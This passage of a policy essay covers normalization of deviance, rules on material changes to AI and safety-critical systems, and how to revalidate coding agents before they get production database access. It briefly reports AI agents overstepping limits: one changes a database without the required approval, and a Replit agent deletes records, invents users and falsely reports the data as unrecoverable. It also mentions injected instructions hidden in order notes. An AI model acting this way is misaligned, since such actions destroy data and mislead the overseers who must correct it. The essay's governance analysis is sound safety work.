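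| Larger scale | Exposure increases | The rate per mile or session stays about the same |

### Four signs to look for

Four pieces of evidence would together distinguish Vaughan's process from most of these alternatives:

1. a written standard for how the system should behave;
2. a recorded anomaly that departs from it;
3. a decision by someone with authority to accept the anomaly;
4. a later expansion whose justification cites that acceptance.

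The *Challenger* case had all four features: the design did not allow for O-ring erosion, engineers recorded erosion after flights, NASA formally accepted it, and officials cited the limited erosion on an earlier flight when they considered the final launch. That launch also expanded the shuttle's operating envelope, because the shuttle had never launched in such cold.

The same history might be much shorter with an agent. Suppose a company's rules require its coding agent to ask before changing any database. The agent changes a test copy without asking, an engineer logs this, and a manager decides that it doesn't matter because the data are fake. Two months later, someone requests production database access for the agent and cites its unapproved changes as a qualification, writing that it "has been running migrations unattended for weeks without trouble".

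Fatigue would not normally produce the third sign, and a larger fleet would not by itself produce the third or fourth. Justified learning could produce all four, since a team may analyse an anomaly, correctly find it harmless and later rely on that finding. The signs are therefore a reason to re-examine the acceptance and judge whether it was sound.

By Feynman's standard, accepting an anomaly is sound if the team understands its cause well enough to know how bad it could get under the new conditions, and unsound if the main argument is that nothing happened last time. Barkett and colleagues also suggest checking what prompted each change in a company's safety policy. A company that is learning would be expected to change its policies after new safety information, while one that is normalizing deviance would be expected to make them more permissive after competitive events, such as a rival's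 release.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's construction-zone failures show the first two signs. The company's release criteria cover traffic rules, and a car that drives past a ramp closure sign plainly breaks one. Waymo recorded the events and reported them to NHTSA.

The third sign is mostly absent. *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Cars Drive Into Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the company's safety committee restricted driving the day after five of the April incidents, and again in May. Restricting service is close to the opposite of accepting a risk. However, one car had made the same mistake on 11 April, and Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* notes that the recall report shows no immediate action. Waymo may have judged that event tolerable, or may still have been investigating when the next five occurred.

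There is also no public evidence of the fourth sign. When the cars returned in June, Waymo relied on a software update and did not argue that the earlier intrusions had proved harmless. If Waymo used the lack of collisions or injuries in November as a reason to return to freeways, it would be repeating the argument about a safety factor of three.

On this evidence, normalization of deviance explains the case poorly. Koopman's explanation, that Waymo has repeatedly relied on quick fixes that failed, fits better, though it has something in common with Vaughan's account. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how NASA's engineers protected the joints with heat-resistant putty, and how the shuttle's repeated safe returns made such fixes appear to work. Waymo's cars were back on freeways for more than four months before the incidents that led to California's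 ban, so the June update could have looked successful for much of that time. To rule out normalization, an outsider would need to know why the safety committee reopened freeways, including whether it had decided that some rate of intrusions was tolerable.

Recurring failures alone do not prove that a company has accepted them. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* reports that in the two years since the Cruise crash, robotaxis have kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. The companies may have accepted this behaviour or tried and failed to correct it, and the crash reports look the same in either case.

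### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default is a closer match, though no disaster has followed it. The first sign is weak, because Anthropic has published no limit on how many dangerous commands a reviewer may miss. Still, the obvious purpose of a permission prompt is to have someone consider the command before it runs.

The second sign is clear, since Anthropic recorded both how readily users approved prompts and that the classifier missed some real oversteps. The third sign is present too, because Anthropic released auto mode anyway and published these findings, openly accepting a known weakness.

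For the fourth, Anthropic cited that habitual approval in its case for the new default, so the average user's lax review became the standard that auto mode had to beat. This resembles the moving standard at NASA.

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier against human reviewers and deliberate attacks, rather than arguing that auto mode was safe because nothing had gone wrong. NASA had no comparable test of the O-rings in the cold. The evidence for Claude Code therefore fits justified learning better than normalization, although the choice of an average user as the baseline deserves another look.

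The extension of auto mode to other Claude apps is harder to classify. If Anthropic relied on good results from those apps, it was gathering evidence for each new setting. If it relied mainly on having already accepted the risk in Claude Code, the fourth sign would be much stronger. Without published results for each app, outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic relied on its earlier decision.

### Looking before a disaster

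Critics can object that people apply the label "normalization of deviance" only after a disaster, when every earlier compromise looks like a step towards it. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence exists only after the failure. Vaughan found that hindsight had distorted the *Challenger* investigation. Fifteen working engineers joined the discussion the night before the launch, but the commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed launching.

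Predicting a disaster does not answer the objection unless the prediction is specific. Lenny's Newsletter reports Willison's view that prompt injection will probably lead to an "AI Challenger disaster". He may well be right, but the forecast is hard to prove wrong because it has no date and no definition of what would count.

A better reply is that an auditor can look for the four signs while the system is still running, because none of them requires knowing the outcome. But the auditor would find many false alarms. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same official category of catastrophic risk as the boosters, and NASA accepted anomalies on many parts that never caused an accident.

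Suppose that 1 in 100 expansions ends in a serious failure, and that the four signs are present in 90% of those and 10% of the others. An expansion with all four signs would then have a probability of failure of

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%.

These invented figures illustrate what the test could offer. The risk is about eight times the average, which justifies re-examining the accepted anomaly, but 11 out of 12 such expansions would turn out fine. An auditor who predicted a disaster like *Challenger* every time would soon lose credibility.

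The test can also miss real cases. Vaughan could reconstruct NASA's decisions because the agency kept detailed records, and the investigation left more than 122,000 pages in the National Archives. An engineer who notices an agent's overstep, dismisses it and saves an allow rule leaves only a line in a settings file. To detect normalization, a company has to record why it accepted an anomaly and under what conditions, or it won't be able to see the third sign.

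NASA's next accident suggests that records and awareness are not enough either. After *Challenger*, the agency began recording all anomalies, changed its launch reviews and promised to treat the shuttle as experimental. But insulating foam kept breaking off during launches, and NASA came to accept this much as it had accepted O-ring erosion. In 2003, a piece of foam fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia*. Vaughan, who was on the investigation's staff, reports in *System Effects* that NASA had not given its new safety office the direct authority the *Challenger* commission had asked for. The safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

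## Rules on which changes require new evidence

A company that reviews its own warnings can keep tolerating them, so regulators in several industries have written rules about when a change requires new evidence. Each rule has to define a material change, meaning one large enough to require new evidence or approval under that rule. The rules show several ways to define such a change, though regulators did not write them for cases like a coding agent with a database password.

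A rule on which changes need new evidence can require too many reviews or too few. Suppose a company changes its agents' settings 200 times a year and each review takes three working days. Reviewing every change would take 600 working days, or almost three full-time reviewers, who would usually find nothing. Engineers might also put off useful changes, including security fixes. If the company instead reviewed only changes that raise the rate of some harm by more than 10%, smaller increases could compound without any review.

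A regulator can define material changes by kind or by effect. California's DMV lists kinds of change, such as a new area or vehicle model, which makes its rule easy to apply but leaves out anything not on the list. A rule based on effects, like the CPUC's "materially affect" test, can cover changes nobody foresaw. But someone, usually an employee of the company that wants the change, has to estimate the effect before knowing whether a full assessment is necessary.

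### The EU's test for a substantial modification

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

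Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains when a later change makes the initial assessment out of date. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

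Article 43(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the modified system stays with its current user. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. For the new assessment, the Commission's general guide to product rules lets a company reuse earlier test results for anything the modification did not affect.

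Schnurr illustrates the test with a retailer that buys an AI tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses the tool to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the initial assessment did not cover these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the latest year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Lowering the cut-off is a configuration change, since the code and training data stay the same, but it changes who gets an interview. The vendor might also replace the underlying language model. Schnurr does not think the Act gives a clear answer in any of these cases.

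He recommends that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and do not require new evidence, and a list of where risky changes occur. His list covers the model, the tools and data connected to it, the safeguards, and human oversight, but not growth in use.

### Planned changes and new providers

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes.

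Providers can therefore choose how much to include in the initial assessment. A broad assessment takes more work but leaves fewer later changes to reassess, much as Waymo's broad permit lets it add freeways without a new application. This approach is safe only if the evidence covers the whole range. A provider that tested its system with one database and wrote "may connect to other databases" in the documentation would have planned the change but learned little about how the system behaves with those other databases.

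A customer can also become responsible for the assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of someone else's AI system if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot takes on a provider's duties even if it leaves the chatbot's software unchanged.

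The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, then requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. But a provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that does so anyway would have to prove the system's safety with much less information. Schnurr also finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the provider about the modification.

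These rules fit general-purpose systems poorly because such systems have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. If a company gives every employee a general assistant, recruiters may start using it to compare candidates although nobody approved it for recruitment. An agent with access to the company's systems could start comparing candidates on its own while pursuing a broader task. Schnurr considers Article 25 badly suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its behaviour, because the article assumes that somebody decided to change the purpose.

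The Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a vendor begins a staged rollout by giving an updated hiring tool to 5% of its customers, regulators might treat this as deployment of the modified system. The vendor would then need a new assessment before the rollout, even though the rollout was supposed to provide some of the evidence for that assessment. Article 60 separately allows vendors to test high-risk systems on real people if they register a plan and the participants give informed consent. It is unclear how easily a company could use Article 60 for routine comparisons between versions.

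### Postponed duties and missing guidance

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. Until then, the rule on substantial modifications has little practical effect.

A system already on the market by those dates has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recital in the original Act treats a "significant" design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Providers of older systems therefore have a reason to avoid large improvements, which could trigger the full set of duties.

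Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, report that the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May set out which systems count as high-risk, and that they will influence regulators without strictly binding them. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, says they also cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Guidelines on substantial modification itself were still to come in June 2026.

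Schnurr warns the Commission that companies may stop improving their systems if the definition is too broad. His project received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from fewer reassessments, though its publisher says the companies are not responsible for the content. The warning is reasonable because a company that delays a correction to avoid paperwork leaves people exposed to the fault, and it supports making reassessment cheaper as well as less frequent.

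### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same problem with medical software. The maker of a cleared device generally needs new clearance for a major change in intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that wants to retrain its software every few months could spend much of its time waiting for FDA decisions.

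A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review such changes before the company makes them. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against fixed acceptance criteria and release the update.
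3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. The software gives medical staff instructions for moving the probe to capture heart ultrasound images. In one of the studies behind the authorisation, nurses who were not ultrasound specialists used it.

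The maker of a similar device might want to retrain it on scans from more patients. Its protocol could require the new version to help nurses capture usable images at least as often as the old one, on a test set that engineers had never used for training. The plan would let the company release the new version without another application only if it passed. Guiding scans of a different organ would fall outside the plan and normally need a new application.

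The FDA's method gives an outsider more control than the EU exemption does, because the agency reviews the tests and pass marks before the company has any results to defend. Under the EU Act, providers of most systems with a purpose listed in Annex III carry out the conformity assessment themselves. However, the FDA's method depends on knowing in advance what will change, which is realistic for retraining on new scans but much harder for an agent whose users may connect any of thousands of tools.

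### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance on these models. Banks were to validate a model before using it, validate material changes, and review every model at least once a year.

US regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew it and announced the new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Under the new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, regulators still expect validation before first use in most cases. The timing of later validation depends on factors including the "frequency and scope of model changes". If a bank wants to use a model for something new, sound practice "involves considering additional analysis"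 of that use and reviewing the existing controls.

This is softer than a rule that material changes need validation. MathWorks' *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026) points out that the old guidance spelled out change control and the new text does not. MathWorks, which sells modelling software, argues that banks should not read the omission as permission, because supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. That is correct, but the regulators also wrote that failing to follow the guidance will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. A bank that skips validation after a change therefore faces less supervisory risk than before, at least until the model causes problems.

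The new guidance handles growth in use better than most rules. It measures a model's importance partly by exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio that depends on it. A bank can give a minor model light treatment but should watch for conditions that would make its use material. A model could therefore need closer review because the bank relies on it more, even if nobody has changed it.

The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the model risk guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls under their own risk management. As a result, banks have more federal guidance on validating an old credit-scoring formula than on an agent that could delete loan records. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers will have to resolve many of the concerns about agents themselves. In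 April, the regulators said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. They had not yet done so by 9 July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. The regulator expects these banks to have each model independently validated in proportion to its importance, including when the model changes. The statement's definition of a model is broader than the American one because the output can be qualitative as well as quantitative. A language model could meet that definition, since it uses statistical methods to turn input into output. It is less certain that a coding agent built on one would, and much may depend on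 how the bank classifies it.

### Vehicle software and state laws

UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it, which include EU members but not the United States. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing updates, and before each update it must assess and record whether the new software could affect anything that an authority checked when it approved the vehicle type. This includes whether the update adds or enables functions that were absent or switched off at the time, and whether the original test results still cover the updated vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority before releasing it.

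The regulation requires the initial screening and a record of it, even when no new approval turns out to be necessary. It also covers switching on a function that was already in the car, which a rule about new code might miss. But the screening works only if engineers can tell what an update affects. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change in how the software predicted the behavior of other road users, and an engineer might not have connected that change with stopping for buses.

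California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified one. The requirement covers new and modified models, so a customer who gives an agent a new password does not trigger it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, required companies that use AI for important decisions about people to complete a new impact assessment within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Lawmakers later postponed the law.

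California's privacy regulations come closer to addressing configuration changes to AI agents. A business that has to assess the risk of handling personal data must update its assessment within 45 days of a material change, including one that makes harm more likely or weakens a safeguard. Removing an agent's approval prompt could plausibly qualify. But the duty covers only certain activities, such as selling personal data or processing sensitive data, and the business can update its assessment weeks after making the change.

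### The production password under each rule

In the running example, an ordinary company gives its coding agent a password that lets it change the live orders database. The table shows how each rule would treat this new access. Entries marked "uncertain" depend on interpretations that no regulator or court has settled.

| Rule | Does it apply to the agent? | Does the new access trigger it? | Who must act? | Evidence due |
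|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No, because Annex III does not list ordinary software work | No; uncertain if the database serves recruitment or critical infrastructure | Nobody; in the uncertain cases, perhaps the company as a new provider | None; otherwise a conformity assessment, once the duties apply |
| FDA device clearance | No, the agent is not a medical device | No | Nobody | None |
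| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | No, it excludes agentic AI | No | A bank decides under its own policies | None specified |
| UK bank statement, SS1/23 | Uncertain, and only at a bank within its scope | Probably, if the bank treats the agent as a model and the change as material | The bank, through independent validators | Validation in proportion to the risk |
| UN Regulation 156 | No, the agent is not vehicle software | No | Nobody | None |
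| California frontier AI law | Only to the developer of the underlying model | No, the model is unchanged | Nobody | None |
| Colorado's 2024 law, original text | No, the agent does not make important decisions about people | No | Nobody | None |
| California privacy regulations | Usually not for ordinary order records | Uncertain if the data are sensitive | The business that holds the data | An updated risk assessment within 45 days |

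For the company in the example, no rule in the table clearly requires new evidence before the agent receives the password. This would be true even if a mistaken command could delete every order, because most of these rules depend on what the system is for, not how much damage it can do.

The result could change with the contents of the database. If the database held job applications and the agent wrote a script to reject some of them, the agent would be taking part in recruitment, one of the purposes in Annex III. The draft guidelines on linked actions suggest that this might make it high-risk, but it is unclear who would have changed its purpose. If an electricity company gave the agent access to grid controls, a regulator could argue that the agent had become a safety component, because the Act's amended definition covers components whose failure endangers people or property. The company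 could reply that the agent only maintains the software.

The FDA's quality regulation can also apply to an agent used as a tool. Since February 2026, it has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires medical device makers to validate software used in their quality management systems. They must do this before first use and, as appropriate, after changes to the software "or its application". If a device maker gave its coding agent write access to a live database of product complaints, this would probably count as a change of application, even with the same model and tools. The company would then need evidence that the agent was fit for that work. The rule applies whether or not the agent itself is a regulated product, because the records matter to patients' safety.

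### Whether the rules count changes together

The FDA has the clearest cumulative rule. In its 2017 guidance on software changes, it tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the most recently cleared one and to consider the combined effect of all changes since then. If an increase of more than 10% required a review, the second of two 9% increases would trigger one, because it would bring the total to about 19%. The impact assessment in a change control plan applies the same principle to planned changes.

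UN Regulation 156 has a partly similar effect. The manufacturer has to ask whether the original test results still cover the vehicle, so an honest answer should account for earlier updates. The regulation sets no numerical limit on how far a vehicle may drift from the version tested, so much depends on the judgment of the engineer who answers.

It is unclear whether a series of small updates can together count as a substantial modification under the EU Act. The comparison with the initial conformity assessment provides a fixed baseline, but the definition refers to "a change", so a provider could argue that no single update is substantial. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check for cumulative changes, and that regulators weigh this against the extra work for companies. A yearly check would take far less work than a full review of every update, but a system could drift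 for most of a year before anyone noticed.

A change to one system can also affect another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's vendor retrains it under a plan approved in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores that follow a different pattern from those it was tested on, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Each vendor could correctly report that it had made no substantial modification.

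The US bank guidance comes closest to covering this case, because it advises banks to assess models together as well as separately, including how they depend on one another and on shared data. Such an assessment would help a bank find two models that rely on the same faulty input. It might not reveal twenty small changes to one model over two years, and the guidance excludes the agents to which a bank may be adding tools and passwords every month.

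## What revalidation would mean for an AI agent

No current rule clearly requires new evidence before the coding agent gets the production password, so a company that wants such evidence has to design its own procedure. The company needs to know exactly what it approved, notice when that changes, and decide which changes require new tests. Researchers have proposed tools for each of these tasks, but most published tests of the tools are simulations or small trials.

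### A record of the approved configuration

The procedure starts with a list of the agent's parts, which in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) includes the model, its instructions, its tools, the documents it can search and the supporting software. A program calculates a hash of each part, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes. Comparing the running agent's hashes with the approved ones reveals any difference. The paper keeps this check separate from grading the agent's answers, because an agent can give acceptable answers with the wrong tool or instructions.

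*KYA* (2026) applies the same idea to 18 settings that affect what an agent may do. When one changes, the software records the difference and sends it to an operator for review. It also flags mismatches between the company's stated level of human oversight and what people actually do, such as when the company states that a person approves each action but the agent mostly runs alone.

These hashes can miss changes that leave the settings the same. *KYA* excludes changes in the vendor's model, in how a tool works and in the documents an agent searches. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on using language models to apply legal rules, found that a model's behaviour had changed without an announcement or a new name. Only repeated testing could reveal such a change.

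The record also has to list which database each credential opens and what access it gives. Otherwise the record would not show the engineer's edit to the password file, which leaves the model, tools and instructions unchanged.

### Approval that lapses when something changes

Surapani and colleagues suggest binding an agent's credentials to its model, instructions, tools and memory. If any of these changed, the credentials would stop working until someone authorised the agent again. They present this as a direction for research and have not built it. A strict version would be unworkable because an agent's memory can change with every conversation. They also suggest requiring reauthorisation only for significant changes in capability. Elsewhere they recommend reapproval when someone adds a tool, a tool's description changes (tool-set drift), or the agent begins to delegate work to other agents.

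*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) includes a simple version of this check in a simulation. Just before an agent calls its model, the software compares the model, the tools and a hash of the instructions with the approved versions, and stops if anything differs. It does not check the computer the agent runs on or repeat the check for other agents that later receive the request.

A company can trust such measurements when it makes them itself, but a customer or regulator may want proof. *AI Identity* (2026) explains how remote attestation provides it. Protected hardware produces a cryptographic statement that a distant machine is running specific, unmodified code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) tested this on Amazon's cloud with an agent whose actions pass through a safety filter. Verification correctly failed in all ten trials in which the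 researchers altered the filter's code, and in all 200 in which they tampered with the proof or the agent's response. But the model ran at an outside provider, so the proof covered the request to the model and not the model itself. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that also measures the model and data.

Attestation proves which code ran, but the code may still be unsafe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an auditor can tie a report to the code's hash, so that anyone who verifies the hash knows the report applies. A company could tie its test results to a configuration in the same way, so that an approval would come with its evidence.

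### Permissions that expire

Expiry dates end old permissions that people forget to remove. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a credential specifies the task, scope and period for which it is valid. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) adds a mandate signed by a person, separate approval for individual actions, and keys held in hardware so that nobody can persuade the agent to hand them over.

A time limit is only a rough substitute for the end of a task, because a credential can stay valid after the task ends or expire halfway through it. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user grants an hour of database access and cancels it after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has kept a copy of the credential, and the system must also deal with any query already running.

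### Tests for each new combination

A model that behaves well in one product may overstep in another, so test results apply only to the combination of model, product, tools and instructions that was tested. A company can test the combination it is about to use, but it cannot test every possible one. Three models, four products and any selection from ten tools make 12,288 combinations, before counting different instructions.

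*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that a company write down the behaviour it relies on, group its tests by risk, and block any model update that fails. The researchers tried this on seven Claude models in what they call an exploratory trial, running each prompt three to five times by hand through a website that does not show exact version numbers. Five runs without a failure can rule out a failure that happens most of the time, but they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

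### Expansion inside a fixed limit

*AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) presents and tests a system that widens an agent's configuration only when a task requires it. The agent starts with a minimal configuration, and a separate check determines whether it completed the task. If it failed, the system diagnoses what was missing and adds only that, such as one tool or more background material. A policy outside the model limits how far the configuration can widen, and the system can request a permission but cannot grant it to itself.

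On 58 test tasks, AgentBetta completed 53, compared with 54 for an agent that had everything from the start. AgentBetta had a median of zero tools available, and the other agent had a median of five. An agent with a small, fixed configuration completed only four tasks. Across a larger set of runs, AgentBetta's diagnosis never identified a need that did not exist, but it overlooked about 65% of the missing tools. After some successes, the system removed one capability and repeated the task. Half of the 156 trials that removed a tool still succeeded, so those agents had more access than they needed. Babu reports no such trials for permissions.

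These tasks used a predictable stand-in for a language model, so they test the controller and not a real agent. On eight real software problems, attempted twice each, AgentBetta succeeded in one of 16 attempts and a specialised coding agent succeeded in 12. No forbidden operation succeeded in the main tests. In the comparisons with other agents, every agent ran behind the same enforcement layer, so the result is due to that layer. The check after each step measures only whether the task succeeded, so it can show that the agent needed database access but not that the access was safe.

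### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the closest proposal to a robotaxi permit, a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. The paper defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch or switch the agent off. To get a certificate, the developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent stays within the stated level. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would then run private tests.

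A change to the agent's tools or environment could invalidate its certificate. The essay's example is a new tool that can alter a database. The developer would then have to renew the certificate, though the outside body could handle minor updates faster. The essay reports no trial of this scheme.

The certificate would limit how independently an agent works, but it would not show that the agent is safe. An agent that asks before every deletion could keep its certificate even if its user approves every request without reading it. The scheme also relies on the developer to renew the certificate, but the customer often changes the agent's configuration.

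### Revalidating the database agent

Before granting the production password, the company should ask whether the agent needs it. *Confidently Wrong* describes a system in which a language model helps write rules, people test them, and ordinary software then applies them without the model. In the same way, the agent could write a script that removes duplicate orders, and an engineer could review and run it, so the agent would never access the live database.

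If the work varies too much for a script, the company could proceed as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Define the new context.** Like Waymo, the company would approve the system only for a specific context. It would record the model version, product, instructions, tools and permission mode, the tables the credential opens, and the task, which is removing duplicate orders. Changing prices or working overnight would fall outside the approval.

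2. **List the new hazards.** A customer who buys the same item twice can look like a duplicate. The agent could lock a table and stop customers from ordering. Live orders also contain delivery notes, in which an attacker could hide instructions. Huang describes a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted 1,206 records, invented four thousand users, and wrongly told the owner that the data were unrecoverable. The list should therefore include false records and false reports.

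3. **Test on a copy.** Engineers add genuine repeat orders and delivery notes with hidden instructions, and a separate program checks the result. If 3,000 varied and independent sessions produce no wrong deletion, the failure rate on similar work is probably below 1 in 1,000. The team also restores the copy from a backup. If backups run hourly and the shop takes 600 orders an hour, a full restore could lose up to 600 orders.

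4. **Start with read access.** The agent examines live orders and proposes deletions, with its route to outside addresses closed. An engineer checks each proposal and carries out the correct ones. This tests the agent's judgment on real data, but not how it uses write access.

5. **Set stopping limits.** The database account can mark orders as deleted but cannot erase them, and the database rejects any change to more than 50 rows. One wrong deletion, or one attempt to get round a limit, ends the trial.

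6. **Grant write access for a fixed period.** The agent can write for two hours each weekday morning for two weeks, while an engineer is present. On the first day, the engineer revokes the credential mid-session to make sure that access really stops.

7. **Review the access.** Someone who did not run the trial compares the database's log with the agent's reports, removes unused permissions and decides whether to renew. A new model version or a wider task sends the agent back to the copy.

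Ten mornings without a failure would prove little, since an agent that fails about one morning in four could still have such a run. The decision to renew would have to rest mainly on the tests, the row limit and the company's ability to undo a deletion.

### What transfers from robotaxis

Much of this procedure resembles Waymo's, including limits set in advance and a supervised first stage, but evidence about driving is easier to accumulate. A robotaxi has one task, its exposure can be counted in miles, and crash records provide a human benchmark. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* that agents take on open-ended tasks, choose their own route to a goal and do not always behave the same way. Sessions are a poor measure of exposure because one may be a single query and another a whole night's work. There is also rarely a human benchmark, because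 few companies could say how often their own engineers make mistakes such as deleting the wrong rows.

The pace also differs. Waymo spent a year preparing for Denver, but a team may change its agent's tools or instructions from one day to the next, so evidence gathered over a year would apply to a configuration no longer in use.

A customer also controls less of the system than Waymo does, because the vendor can replace the model. Soder and colleagues draw on British law, which moves responsibility for a self-driving car's behaviour from the person inside to the companies behind it. They argue for a similar shift as agents become more autonomous. This shift is reasonable when a model misbehaves within its settings, but less so when a customer gives it an administrator's password. They also suggest guidelines on users' responsibilities when configuring an agent.

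In other ways, agents are easier to revalidate than robotaxis. A company can run many tests of an agent at once and can copy the database it works on, whereas it cannot copy the city a robotaxi drives in. Software can also enforce a 50-row limit more reliably than a car can recognise a closed lane.

### Objections and a graded scheme

Fully revalidating an agent after every change would waste effort. Surapani and colleagues propose grading individual actions by risk. Low-risk reading would need only a narrow credential and a log, while outside messages, payments, deletions, software releases and permission changes would need the owner's fresh approval. A company could grade configuration changes in a similar way.

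| Kind of change | Example | What the company does first |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, internal, no new privilege | Reading another folder in the same project | Records the change automatically |
| Same reach, but behaviour may differ | A new model version for a read-only agent | Repeats a standard set of tests |
| Irreversible, outward-facing or privileged | Write access to live orders, or email to customers | Carries out a full review and grants access for a fixed period |

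The most obvious objection is the time revalidation would take. Reviewing 200 changes a year at three days each would take 600 working days. If ten of them needed a full review, 40 needed half a day of testing and the rest needed only an automatic record, the total would be 50 days. Someone still has to build the checks. Surapani and colleagues note that this expense falls largely on the companies that run the tools, while others get much of the benefit. They also note that developers will go around a process that makes their work harder.

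Delay can also cause harm, especially if it holds up a security fix. A change that only removes access can take effect at once. A company can approve a range of predictable additions and their tests in advance, as the FDA does for medical software. It can also grant emergency access with a short expiry and review the grant the next day.

Approval fatigue is a more serious objection, because re-authorisation could become one more prompt that people accept without reading. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking too often encourages people to save broad, lasting approvals, so the scheme has to replace prompts with enforced limits wherever it can. Ten full reviews a year interrupt people far less often than dozens of prompts in one session, and the reviewer can see test results as well as a command.

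Critics can also point out that people can undo most of what agents do, as Anthropic's sample of actions suggests. This is a good reason to leave ordinary edits alone, as the scheme does. But an action is reversible in practice only if someone notices the mistake in time and knows how to repair it. Replit's customer could have recovered his data, but the agent told him he couldn't. Other actions, such as sending a customer list to a stranger, can't be undone at all.

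Tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, so reviewers have to grade the whole configuration, not just the new item. They should also compare it with the last configuration that had a full review, so that a series of small changes eventually triggers another full review.

### What guidance and vendors require now

Huang writes that Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI calls for risk assessment at the outset, bounded permissions, human accountability, technical controls, testing and continuous monitoring. Surapani and colleagues class the framework as soft law and add that it lists traceability and auditability as requirements. Bounded permissions and testing are parts of revalidation. Huang objects that the framework still depends largely on identifying risky actions before harm accumulates, so a series of permitted steps could lead to a result nobody authorised.

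A cybersecurity centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued a non-binding concept paper on agents. According to Surapani and colleagues, the paper identifies gaps in authentication, governance and proof of who did what, and calls for logs that agents cannot tamper with. Such logs would help with the last step of the database procedure, where the reviewer needs a record independent of the agent.

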